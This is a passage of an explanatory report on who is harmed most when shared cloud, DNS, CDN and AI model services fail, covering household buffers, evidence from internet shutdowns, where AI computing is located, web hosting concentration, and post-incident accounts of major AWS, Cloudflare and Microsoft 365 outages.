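# Who is harmed most when shared AI and cloud services fail: countries, populations and providers' duties

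## What it means for a country to have slack when digital services fail

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet from a company that runs them in large data centres. Banks, phone companies, aid agencies, public offices and AI firms in most countries do this. Many rent from the same few providers, most of them American, so one fault can stop services in many countries at once. An outage is a period when a service stops or works too badly to use. The harm it causes varies greatly between countries and between households. Much of this variation is due to differences in slack, which is whatever lets people get through an outage without serious harm.

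In an invented example, a fault in a foreign data centre on a Friday morning stops a bank's card payments, a mobile money service and the database an aid agency uses to release cash transfers. Mobile money customers hold an account with a phone company or similar firm, use it by phone and withdraw cash through local agents. Engineers fix the fault ten hours later.

During a ten-hour outage, a salaried worker can't pay by card at the supermarket. She has some cash, a card from another bank and food at home, so she loses only five minutes. A market trader sells tomatoes to people who pay by phone, and few of them carry cash. By evening she has lost most of a day's income, some of the tomatoes have spoiled, and she can't pay the wholesaler for tomorrow's. A displaced family was expecting an aid transfer that morning. It has no savings, and the shopkeeper won't give it any more credit. The agency's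 staff don't clear the backlog until Monday, so the family eats less while it waits three days for the money.

### The layers between a phone and a service

When one of the trader's customers tries to pay, the phone first connects to an access network, which is the masts or lines of a local operator. If that network fails, everyone in town on that operator loses service. A customer with a SIM card from a second operator can still connect, unless both operators use the same mast or power line.

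If the payment company's computers are abroad, the request travels on through an international cable, often on the seabed, which a whole country may share. Having several cables helps less than it seems to. In Developing Telecoms' *When the Cloud sneezes*, Tony O'Sullivan, head of the network operator RETN, explains that traffic crowds onto the cheaper routes, so that much of the diversity exists only on paper. A cable fault also need not cut a country off to do damage. TechTrendsKE's *How distance, dependence, and design decide who feels an outage*, a Kenyan trade commentary, points out that a long detour can leave a service reachable but too slow for a payment or an identity check. (Both pieces offer informed opinion and no measurements.)

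The phone also needs an address for the request. The domain name system (DNS) provides it by turning a name, such as a bank's web address, into the number of a particular machine. Thousands of companies may use the same DNS supplier, and a fault there leaves their machines running but impossible to find. Many services also sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), a set of machines close to users that stores copies of pages and often filters attacks before passing requests on. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud arm, says it runs its own CDN and DNS from more than 410 sites in over 90 cities. The failure of one site affects only nearby users, but a bad setting that the company sends to every site can affect all its customers at once.

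A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company sells as one location. Each AWS region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with independent power and cooling. Zones in a region lie up to about 100 km apart, so that a fire or flood in one should spare the others. A payment company that spreads its work over several zones can therefore keep running if one building fails. But customers in several countries may share the same region. Franco Chiam of the research firm IDC told Developing Telecoms that many countries in Asia-Pacific and other emerging markets have no region of their own, so firms there place their systems in hubs such as Singapore, Tokyo, Dubai or Frankfurt.

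The control plane is the part of a cloud service that creates, configures and directs resources, while the data plane does the users' work. According to AWS, data planes are simpler and fail less often, and machines that are already running keep running when the control plane fails. But customers may be unable to make changes during the failure, such as starting spare machines after losing a zone. AWS therefore advises them to have the spares running beforehand. A service that needs six machines across three zones should run nine, three in each, so that six remain after any one zone fails. This means paying for 50% more machines, so firms with little money will presumably often go without the spares.

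Some control planes also serve most of the world from one place. AWS runs the control planes for its identity service, public DNS and CDN in a single region in Virginia. A firm whose machines are in Cape Town can keep serving its users during a fault in Virginia, but may be unable to change staff permissions or redirect its web address. After the AWS outage of October 2025, the technology analysis firm theCUBE Research concluded that spare zones absorb physical failures within a region but don't protect against a shared control plane or DNS fault.

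Services that use AI depend on one more layer, the model provider. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs a large model on data-centre chips and lets other companies' software send it requests. A bank's chatbot and a clinic's translation tool may use the same model, and if it fails, both fail. Model providers often rent their computing from cloud companies too, so faults in the cloud region or control plane can also disrupt their customers' services.

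An alternative therefore helps only if it avoids the layer that failed. Two mobile money services in the same cloud region provide little backup for each other in a regional outage, but they are good backups if the fault is in one company's software. Cash avoids nearly all the layers, at least until the cash machines run out.

### Dependence, duration, substitutes and buffers

Four quantities determine how much an outage hurts:

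- Dependence is the share of a population's essential activity that passes through the failed service.
- Duration is how long people go without the service. As with the displaced family, this can be much longer than the fault itself.
- A substitute is another way to do the same thing during the outage, such as cash, a second network, a paper list or another AI model.
- A buffer is a stock that buys time, such as savings, food, prepaid electricity or aid supplies already in place.

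Slack consists of substitutes and buffers. Most rich countries depend heavily on card payments but have plenty of slack for them. A country with only moderate dependence can still have almost no slack.

Mobile money shows how two places that look alike can differ. According to the World Bank, 40% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, up from 27% in 2021. In Latin America and the Caribbean the share was 37%, up from 22%. On these numbers the same outage should do about the same harm in both. But the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025), which accompanies its survey of how adults pay, save and borrow, identifies Sub-Saharan Africa as the region with the largest share of adults who have only mobile money. More people there would have no bank account to switch to. (Account ownership is itself a rough guide to dependence, since some people use their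 account every day and others hardly at all.)

Household financial buffers are thin across much of the world. The World Bank (2025) found that about a third of adults in low- and middle-income countries could cover more than two months of expenses if they lost their main source of income. In the Arab countries in this group, 28% of adults could cover only two weeks, according to the World Bank's *Digital Connectivity and Financial Inclusion in Low- and Middle-Income Arab Countries* (2025). The World Economic Forum's *Why financial health should be a global priority* (2026) reports that 32% of adults buy groceries on credit, so many households depend on a shopkeeper's buffer as well as their own.

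These surveys measure how people would cope with losing an income, whereas an outage cuts off access to money they already have. Even savings that would last two weeks are no buffer during a ten-hour outage if they are in a mobile money account that people can't use until the service is restored.

Help from relatives has the same weakness. Nalubwama (2026), in *Africa leads the world in mobile money transactions*, reports that family, friends and community groups are still the main safety net in Sub-Saharan Africa, and much of that help is now sent by phone. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effects of Mobile Money on Household Financial Resilience in Kenya* summarises an older study of Kenyan households after a bad economic shock. Those without M-PESA, the country's main mobile money service, cut their spending by 7–10%. Users barely cut theirs, because they received more money, from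 more people and from further away. An outage during a drought would therefore cut off this help just when households were relying on it.

People who don't use a service lose little directly when it stops. About a fifth of adults worldwide had no financial account in 2024, and a farmer who sells for cash may not notice that a payment network is down. Coda Story's *Myanmar says its internet blackout is for “the people.” Research suggests otherwise* reports the consultancy Deloitte's estimate, made for Facebook, that a one-day internet blackout costs $0.6 million per 10 million people (6 cents each) where few are online and up to $23.6 million ($2.36 each) where many are. Some of the gap probably reflects only the higher output of well-connected countries, so it's a poor guide to hardship. A loss of $2.36 may be trivial to a salaried worker, while a much smaller sum matters to a family waiting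 for a transfer. Non-users can also lose indirectly. For example, a grandmother without a phone may live on money her son sends to a neighbour's phone.

The most exposed populations are therefore probably those that adopted a digital service quickly and either let the older alternative decline or never had much of one, not the least connected ones. For the same reason, one can't estimate the harm from losing a network by assuming it equals the gains that studies found when the network arrived.

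### What shutdowns can and can't show

Evidence on this comes from provider outages, cable breaks, physical damage from war or weather, and shutdowns, which are deliberate cuts of internet or payment services, usually on a government's orders. All of it is incomplete, and it is probably thinnest for the places with the least slack. After a large outage, a provider may explain in detail what broke, but it rarely knows what the users of its customers' services lost. Many network outages attract no attention, partly because, as APNIC's *IODA* (2024) observes, the people affected have no connection with which to report them.

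Government internet shutdowns provide natural experiments that researchers could not create themselves. When a shutdown begins at a known hour and covers a known area, researchers can compare conditions there with those in the weeks before and in neighbouring areas.

The cleanest case comes from the Indian state of Rajasthan, where authorities cut mobile internet from 6 am to 6 pm on 26 September 2021 to prevent cheating in a teachers' exam. In *Free Discontinuity Regression*, Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2023) used phone location records, including satellite positions that some phones stored while offline and sent later. They compared activity within 150 metres of some 108,000 shops and other commercial sites with activity on the three previous Sundays. At the eastern edge of the shutdown, activity fell by about 35%, which they cautiously converted to a 25% fall in economic output. They found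 no sign of a rebound the next day. Hardly anyone had a substitute, because only 3.74% of India's internet subscribers had a wired connection.

Even this evidence is uncertain, because only about a quarter of the usual phone signal survived the cut, and the owners of those phones may not be typical. The exam also drew hundreds of thousands of candidates, which could have changed where people went that day even without the cut. But the estimated drop in activity follows the edge of an area of the state where phones stayed connected, which points more to the lost connection than to the exam.

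*Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) compared 219 national shutdowns with 714 spontaneous national outages between January 2018 and August 2021. In a summary of the work, Bischof and colleagues list power failures, severe weather, cable cuts, misconfiguration and cyberattacks as causes of the spontaneous outages. The median shutdown lasted 5.5 hours, and the median spontaneous outage lasted 2 hours. Shutdowns also recurred sooner, with a median of one day between the start of one and the start of the next in the same country, compared with 39 days for spontaneous outages. Losing the connection day after day runs down a household's buffers in a way that a single outage of the same length would not.

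Timing is the bigger problem. A shutdown was about 16 times as likely on an election day as on other days and 9 times as likely on a day of protest, while spontaneous outages showed no such pattern. The World (2019) found empty pavements in Chinhoyi, Zimbabwe, in January 2019 after a shutdown cut off the internet that remittance agents need to pay out cash. The government had also just sent soldiers to crush protests over fuel prices, so nobody can say how much of that month's lost trade was due to the shutdown and how much to the soldiers.

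Cross-country statistics don't solve this problem. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, studied 92 countries and estimated that each additional day of shutdown costs $86.58 per person. That equals a full day's output in a country producing about $31,600 per person a year, and most countries that order shutdowns are far poorer. So the figure probably includes damage from the surrounding crisis, or effects that last well beyond the day. Tagat and colleagues note that countries with shutdowns differ systematically from those without, with more protests and riots, and that cause is difficult to establish.

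Shutdowns also tend to remove the substitutes that a cloud failure leaves in place. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) tracked how many Iranian machines were visible from outside the country in January 2026. The count fell by 98.7% for the state telecom company, 95.5% for commercial internet providers and 94.4% for mobile networks, so a second SIM card would have been little use. Satellite links are no longer a dependable substitute. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) recorded 14 cuts to satellite internet in 2025, up from four the year before. Its total for 2025 was 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, 125 of them tied to conflict. That total includes blocks on single platforms as well as full blackouts, so it can't be used as a count of days without internet.

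On the whole, then, shutdowns probably do more harm than an ordinary cloud outage would, but there are exceptions. Several districts in Rajasthan announced the cut days ahead, which gave people time to withdraw cash, whereas a provider's fault comes without warning. A cloud failure can also stop a bank's own systems, and with them its branches and cash machines, which a cut to mobile internet may leave working.

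## Where cloud and AI computing is located, and who relies on it

Whether a cloud failure affects a country depends on where its banks, phone companies and public offices keep their systems. Cloud companies publish the locations of their regions, but they rarely reveal each region's size or which countries' customers use it. Researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence, such as which chips customers can rent in each region and which company's servers respond when someone opens a popular website.

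### Where customers can rent AI chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) is a census of AI computing in the public cloud, which anyone can rent. In October 2023, the researchers went through the websites and customer interfaces of three US companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese companies (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and listed every cloud region. For each region, they recorded whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), chips that developers use to train and run AI models.

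They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent the chips in 101 of those regions, 27 of them in China, 22 in the US and 52 everywhere else. Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- The Compute North consists of 17 countries with chips powerful enough to train advanced models (Nvidia's A100 from 2020 or H100 from 2023). It includes the US, China, India and much of western Europe.
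- The Compute South consists of 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, where the best chip was the V100 from 2017. It may be too slow for training but is adequate for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.
- The Compute Desert is everywhere else. It contains some rich countries, such as Norway and Belgium, and all of the world's low-income countries.

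For outages, the difference between the South and the Desert matters more than the difference between the North and the South. If a training run stops for a day, few people outside the AI company notice, but if inference stops, a clinic loses its translation tool and a bank loses its chatbot. A Desert country that uses cloud AI probably relies on machines abroad and the cables that connect to them.

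Even a country with its own AI chips may rely on computing abroad. A Brazilian bank's chatbot may send its requests to a model that runs in the US, even if chips are for rent in São Paulo. The census also doesn't distinguish a region with a handful of GPUs from one with thousands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts about this, some from the cloud companies, and none could or would give numbers. The experts generally agreed that US regions probably have more of any given chip. The census also left out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud companies and private clusters such as Meta's, so a country in the Desert may have some AI computing that the researchers didn't count.

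The same team later repeated the study with three European providers added. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, in 33 countries. (The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 countries for the same study.) Nine of the 33 countries had chips suited only to inference. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa was the only African one.

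The 2023 census also listed Argentina, Chile and Peru, but their absence from the later count does not show that South America lost capacity. All three had only V100s, which the providers may have retired or the researchers may have stopped counting. The number of Chinese regions with AI chips also fell between the two counts, from 27 to 22, even though China was investing heavily in AI.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now runs an automated version of the census that queries the providers' systems for each availability zone. This version doesn't yet cover Oracle, and neither did the two Oxford counts. The gap matters for Africa because Oracle announced plans in 2024 for cloud regions in Kenya and Morocco, and all three counts would miss any it has opened there.

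Even so, cloud infrastructure has large geographic gaps. Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics, quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*, points out that cloud companies have expanded in several African markets through small local sites and partners' buildings, while full regions remain in a few hubs. The World Bank attributes these gaps to high entry costs, unreliable energy, weak local demand, uncertain regulation and a shortage of cloud expertise. Some of these problems reinforce each other. For example, few local engineers gain cloud expertise when there is no region nearby.

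### How much capacity there is, and Africa's share

A census of cloud regions counts one in Johannesburg the same as one in Virginia, although the Virginia region may be many times larger. The industry compares sizes by the electric power available to a data centre's computers, in megawatts (MW).

Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) places 60% of the world's hyperscale capacity, meaning the data centre capacity of 21 of the largest cloud and internet companies, in 20 cities or states. Fifteen of these markets are in the US, four are in the Asia-Pacific region and one, Dublin, is in Europe. Northern Virginia and the Beijing area together have 17% of the world's hyperscale capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 57%.

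These percentages leave out about half of the world's data centre capacity. *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports Synergy's estimate that hyperscale companies hold 48% of the total. Another 32% is in organisations' own buildings, such as a bank that runs its accounts on its own machines, and the remaining 20% is in other shared facilities. The hyperscale sites in the top 20 markets therefore hold roughly 29% of the world's capacity.

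Published figures for Africa's data centre capacity disagree, and one of them can't be right as printed. *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports on a study by the Africa Data Centres Association, an industry body. The article puts Africa's active capacity at 360 megawatts (MW), or 0.6% of the world's, and the world total at 5.5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,500 MW. But 360 MW is 6.5% of 5.5 GW. A 0.6% share would require a world total of about 60 GW.

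The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point in all the article's world figures. It lists 1.5 GW under construction and 13.5 GW planned worldwide, compared with 238 MW and 656 MW in Africa. If the world figures are multiplied by ten, Africa has 0.65% of capacity now and would have 0.61% if all announced projects were built. That fits the association's forecast that African capacity will triple by 2030 without exceeding 0.6% of the total. Radio Algérie's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026) also reports this forecast. TechAfrica News (2026) attributes the flat share to the association's expectation that world capacity will quadruple over the same period.

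The *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026), from the property consultancy Knight Frank, is more useful because it uses the same counting method for Africa and the world. Its world total of about 60 GW for 2025 also supports the decimal-point explanation. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* cites a higher figure for Africa from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm.

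| Source | Africa | World | Africa's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Data Centres Association, in Mzekandaba | 360 MW | 5.5 GW as printed, probably 55–60 GW | 0.6% |
| Knight Frank, 2025 | 410 MW | 60 GW | 0.7% |
| Knight Frank, forecast for 2026 | 547 MW | 74 GW | 0.7% |
| IFC, in The Guardian Nigeria | about 500 MW | 122 GW (the newspaper's own figure) | 1% as stated, 0.4% on these numbers |

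The figures in the African column differ partly because of timing, since Knight Frank expects the continent's capacity to grow by a third in 2026, but definitions probably account for more of the difference. The association counts "active" load, while the IFC counts everything installed, which may include space that no customer has filled yet. The 122 GW figure presumably covers more kinds of data centre than the others, so dividing the IFC's number by it isn't a fair comparison. Africa's share seems to be about 0.6–0.8%, though the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

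Most African countries have little capacity, even compared with the continent's average. Johannesburg alone accounts for half of Knight Frank's African total. For 2026, the firm forecasts 46 MW in Nairobi and 22 MW in Cairo, compared with 7,117 MW in Ashburn, Virginia, which is 13 times the total for all of Africa. South America has more capacity than Africa, at 1,175 MW, or 1.6% of the world total.

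A small share of the world's megawatts isn't in itself a sign of danger. AI companies are building enormous campuses to train models, which lowers the share of every country without one. A mobile payment needs very little computing, and a national payment system might run on a small fraction of what Nairobi already has. Zibi puts Africa at about 0.3% of the world's public cloud use, but Africans may still depend heavily on the cloud, because a mobile money service can run on a few cheap servers even when millions of people buy food through it.

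### How much of the web runs on one provider

Capacity figures show where machines are but not whose machines people use. Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, measured this for websites. They took the 10,000 sites that users of Google's Chrome browser visited most in each of 150 countries and identified the company whose network served each site's front page. They then calculated a centralization score for each country:

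S = Σ (aᵢ/C)² − 1/C

Here C is the number of sites, aᵢ is the number that provider i serves, and the sum runs over all providers. Squaring the shares gives large providers extra weight. Subtracting 1/C makes the score zero when every site has its own provider. The score approaches 1 when one company serves every site. Habib and colleagues derive the formula as a distance, the least work needed to rearrange the actual distribution of sites into one where no two share a provider. Apart from the small 1/C term, it equals the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which US competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The authorities consider a market competitive if its index is below 0.10 and highly concentrated if it is above 0.18.

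Two invented countries each have ten popular sites. In country A, three providers serve 5, 3 and 2 sites. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Subtracting 0.1 gives a score of 0.28. In country B, four providers serve 6, 2, 1 and 1 sites. The squared shares add up to 0.42, so the score is 0.32. Country B has more providers but is more centralized, because the failure of its largest provider would take down six sites instead of five.

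With 10,000 sites the 1/C term is negligible, and S is then almost exactly the chance that two randomly chosen sites share a provider. This makes it a rough guide to how easily people can find a substitute. Suppose a provider's fault takes down a site in Thailand, the most centralized country, with a score of 0.35. If the user tries another popular site at random, there is about a one in three chance that it is down too. In Iran, which has the lowest score (0.04), the chance is about 1 in 24. In the US, the median country at 0.14, it is about one in seven. (Real substitutes aren't random, of course. Two banks may well pick the same provider because it specialises in banks.)

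Much of the variation comes from Cloudflare, an American company that runs a content delivery network (CDN) and filters attacks for other companies' websites. It serves 60% of popular sites in Thailand and is the largest provider in every country except Japan, where Amazon leads. In Iran, no provider serves more than 14%.

African countries average 0.16 on this measure, close to the world average of 0.14, and range from 0.10 in Burkina Faso to 0.25 in Libya. But unusually few of their popular sites use a domestic provider. The average is 3%, compared with 92% in the US, 65% in Iran and 51% in Russia. American and European companies serve most of the rest, and in several former French colonies, French providers alone serve about a fifth of popular sites.

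The score doesn't account for providers' nationality, so it can make a country look safer than it is. Turkmenistan has the second-lowest score (0.05), but only 4% of its popular sites use domestic providers, while 33% use Russian ones. A dispute with Russia, or a break in the connection to it, could affect a third of those sites at once even though no single company dominates. Iran's low score didn't protect its users in January 2026, when a shutdown cut off nearly all of the country's networks at once.

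These measurements date from May 2023. When Habib and colleagues repeated the hosting measurements in May 2025, the countries' scores had hardly changed (the correlation was 0.98), although Cloudflare's share had risen by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Brazil's score changed most, from 0.14 to 0.24, largely because Cloudflare's share there grew from 36% to 46%.

The 3% figure for Africa is based on lists of the sites people visit, many of which are foreign, so it doesn't mean that African companies place 97% of their own sites with foreign firms. Most of the sites popular in Africa had addresses in North America or Europe, but Habib and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because Africans use many foreign sites or because African site owners host abroad. The difference matters because Kenyans can do without a foreign news site for a day, but they may be unable to pay rent if a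 Kenyan bank's site goes down.

The study also identifies only the company that delivers a page to the user. A Nairobi newspaper with its own server in Kenya counts as a Cloudflare site if Cloudflare stands in front of it. This is right for predicting the effects of a Cloudflare outage, but it misses the newspaper's dependence on its own server and on Nairobi's power supply. The study weights all sites equally, so a football forum counts as much as a hospital. It leaves out mobile money menus that work without a web browser and databases that only an aid agency's staff can open. The sample also excludes countries with fewer than 10,000 sites in Chrome's data, among them Chad, Niger and South Sudan, where people may be least able to cope with an outage.

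### Who runs the data centres

Governments that want to rely less on foreign computing often start by getting data centres built at home, but these may still have foreign operators, who decide which software they run and when to change it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined how common this is by searching for reports of data centre projects in 193 countries other than the US. They found 775 existing or planned projects, worth about $360 billion in total, in 123 of those countries. The data run to the third quarter of 2024.

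US companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of their total value, because they tend to run larger ones. Among projects reportedly meant for AI, the US companies' share of value was 56%. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, mostly in a smaller group of countries that includes Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Domestic companies from neither the US nor China accounted for 11%.

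The biggest weakness of these numbers is that 36% of the value has no known operator. If the unknown part resembles the rest, the US share is about 75% rather than 48%. However, few reports cover Chinese data centres, and including more of these centres would lower the US share. Richardson and colleagues also used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, although a dollar buys more construction in some countries than in others. The pattern is even more lopsided in the later Oxford count, which covers only large cloud companies. The Decoder reports that US companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

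Richardson and colleagues focus mainly on law, because a government can often give orders to its own companies wherever their machines are. They combine their result with Synergy's estimate that 54% of world capacity is inside the US. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the total to 76% of world capacity over which the US government could claim some authority. They describe this as a rough first estimate, and a legal claim doesn't guarantee actual control.

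Local ownership and local hosting protect against different kinds of outage. A foreign provider's cloud region in Cape Town lets a South African bank keep working when a seabed cable breaks, provided everything else the bank needs is also in the country. It gives less protection against a fault in software or a control plane that all the provider's regions share. A domestic operator avoids those faults but may have no second site to switch to if its data centre floods.

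### Why a concentrated market can still be more reliable

None of these measures accounts for how often providers fail. A large cloud company can afford spare machines, engineers on call at night and defences against attacks, while a small local firm may have one building and an unreliable power supply. Habib and colleagues describe CDNs as integral to the resilience of the sites that use them. So when a country's sites move from many local providers to Cloudflare, its score rises, but the average site may well be down for fewer hours a year.

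Who gains from such a move depends on who already has a backup. A market trader might take payments through two services, each on its own local host that is down for 20 hours a year. If the outages are unrelated, both services will be down together for less than three minutes a year on average. If both move to one large cloud company that is down for only five hours a year, she will be unable to take payments for all five hours. A trader with just one payment service benefits from the move, because her yearly downtime falls from 20 hours to five.

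In this simple model, concentration on a reliable provider hurts people who have a substitute and helps those who don't. Adults with only a mobile money account would therefore gain, which weakens the case for opposing concentration on behalf of the poorest.

The model leaves out some things that point the other way. People without a second service often borrow from someone whose service still works, but they can't if every service stops at once. One five-hour outage can also do more harm than ten half-hour ones, since a household's food or cash may last half an hour but not five hours. And if the local hosts share a power grid or a cable, they may fail together, so the trader with two services could lose both for many hours a year even before the move.

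## How a distant fault cuts off users in other countries

On 20 October 2025, a fault in one AWS database service in Virginia disrupted apps in Nigeria, the US and elsewhere for much of the day. The company's post-incident report, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, gives enough detail to follow the failure from one service to the next. (Times below are in Coordinated Universal Time, or UTC, which was an hour behind the clocks in Lagos and London that day.)

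### How an empty DNS record became a 14-hour outage

DynamoDB is a database that companies rent from AWS, and many of AWS's own services keep records in it too. DynamoDB's DNS record changes constantly, so AWS uses programs to update it. One program, the Planner, regularly makes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Another, the Enactor, puts the newest plan into the DNS. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in three availability zones, so updates can continue if a zone fails.

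That morning, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor put one of them into the DNS.
3. The first Enactor got through at last. Its check was now out of date, so it replaced the new plan with its own much older one.
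4. The second Enactor then deleted old plans as part of a routine clean-up. One of these was the plan now in use.

From 06:48, DynamoDB's address in Virginia therefore pointed to no servers. The deletion also stopped the programs from applying any new plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the record at 09:25. By 09:40, customers could reach the database again.

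DynamoDB was unreachable for less than three hours, but the outage lasted nearly 12 more because services that relied on the database had been disrupted in the meantime. The most important was EC2, which rents out virtual machines. A management program must check each of EC2's physical servers every few minutes to keep a kind of lease on it, and a server without a current lease can't host new virtual machines. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 06:48. When the database came back, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once, which took so long that renewals timed out before they finished and had to be queued again.

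AWS had no procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually held back new requests and restarted parts of the program, which cleared the queue by 12:28. Customers could then start machines again, but many of the new machines had no working network connection because the system that sends out network settings had its own backlog, which lasted until 17:36.

It also disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic across a customer's machines and stop using any that fail a health test. Some machines failed the test only because their settings hadn't arrived yet. The load balancers kept removing healthy machines and putting them back until engineers switched off part of this safety feature at 16:36. AWS says the event ended at 21:20, although some customers of Redshift, its data analysis service, waited until 11:05 the next day for it to recover.

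Measurements from outside AWS also show that the disruption outlasted the original fault. Cloudflare fetches pages from many customers' servers in the Virginia region, and its *Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* (2026) reports that the share of responses with errors peaked at 17% at around 08:00. Failed connection attempts did not peak until around 12:00, more than two hours after the database had recovered.

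Machines that were already running kept running, so firms that had followed AWS's advice to keep spares switched on were better placed. But if their software needed DynamoDB, the spares were no help until 09:40. Customers who had paid to keep copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies.

### Why customers abroad lost service

The simplest reason is that many users in other countries had put their systems in Virginia. InfoQ (2025) describes Northern Virginia as AWS's most popular region and reports that the outage affected most AWS services there. A firm with no cloud region in its own country may choose Virginia as readily as a closer hub.

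Customers who had chosen another region could lose service too. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries if they logged in through AWS's identity service. Because of a defect, Redshift in each region used a system in Virginia to look up which groups a user belonged to. Customers with accounts stored in Redshift itself were unaffected. A company might have checked where all its data and machines were and still not have known about this link, since AWS itself treats it as a defect.

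Customers also had trouble getting help. The AWS support site switched to another region as designed, but another system then supplied faulty account information, and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

A firm can also depend on Virginia through its suppliers. Techpoint Africa's *AWS outage disrupt Bamboo, Raenest services* reports that Bamboo, a Nigerian investment app, told users the outage was why some of them couldn't see their US shares. Raenest, a Nigerian payments company, told users of its Geegpay service that their card details would be unavailable. Either firm may have rented from AWS directly or relied on a US partner that did. In the US, the share-trading app Robinhood, Snapchat and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa also had downtime that day. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was out for hours.

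The Nigerian notices show that users temporarily lost access, but not that anyone lost money. People who own US shares are also unlikely to be among those least able to cope with an outage. But effects in Africa are easy to miss. Techpoint Africa reported in an earlier version of its article that the outage had affected no African business.

The timing was worse for Nigeria than for the US. The database failure lasted from 7:48 to 10:40 a.m. in Lagos and London, but from 2:48 to 5:40 a.m. in New York, when most people were asleep. The database was reachable again by the time the American working day began, but AWS was still working through the backlogs, so Americans had problems too.

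### Failures in other shared layers

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 began in the company's content delivery network. Software there estimates how likely each website visitor is to be a bot, using a file that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes and sends to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to this file. The file then exceeded the software's limit of 200 entries, and the software crashed.

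From about 11:20 to 14:30 UTC, visitors to many sites saw an error page even when the sites' own servers were working. Most site owners who wanted to route visitors around Cloudflare couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare tool that had also failed.

The outage affected thousands of sites and services, including the social network X (CyberInsider, 2025). Thailand was probably among the countries harmed most, since most popular sites there use Cloudflare. Some of those sites probably stayed up, though, because the outage did not take down sites that ran on an older version of Cloudflare's software and did not use its bot scores.

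The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 lasted far longer. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultant's summary of Microsoft's final report, dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 UTC on Friday. A set of gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes and other Microsoft services had failed.

A software update in July had introduced a defect that could freeze these servers under heavy load. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines, where it causes less trouble. Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that coincided in November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, the video-call service Teams had moved its traffic onto the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak.

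Whenever a server froze, its traffic moved to the remaining servers, which then became more likely to freeze. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft isolates its regions to keep a failure in one from spreading, but Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that another problem made this isolation ineffective. When engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic froze them again.

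North American demand helped bring down a service in 74 countries, some of which lost more working time than North America did. In New York, the outage ran from late Thursday morning to late Friday morning. In Cape Town, it ran from Thursday evening to Friday evening and covered all of Friday's working hours, though some users had partial access.

In Banda (2026), in *Microsoft outage disrupts email and workplace services across South Africa*, the City of Cape Town reports trouble with email, Teams and shared files and has no confirmed time for their return. The University of Cape Town had similar problems. The British and North American institutions in ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) mostly had another way to work:

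- Britain's National Health Service reported disruption, and its staff worked to keep critical services and appointments going.
- The UK Supreme Court received no emails, but its online portal and contact forms still worked.
- In the US, staff of the city of Austin could neither send nor receive email. Baltimore's emails were late, but its city services ran normally.
- A Toronto hospital network lost some of its email and said that patient care was unaffected.

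Institutions probably understated the harm in such notices, since they like to reassure the public and issued the notices before anyone could count the losses. Some emails never arrived, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), and a person waiting for a decision from a public office may not know that one was sent. The outage also broke the links that AI services from OpenAI and Anthropic use to read users' Microsoft accounts.

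According to a commentary in the Tanzania Daily News (2026), the outage didn't affect Tanzania directly. This is unlikely to be literally true, since some organisations there presumably use Microsoft 365. But the country's mobile money services seem to have kept working, and with almost 76 million active accounts, they matter far more to poor households than office email does.

### Cable breaks

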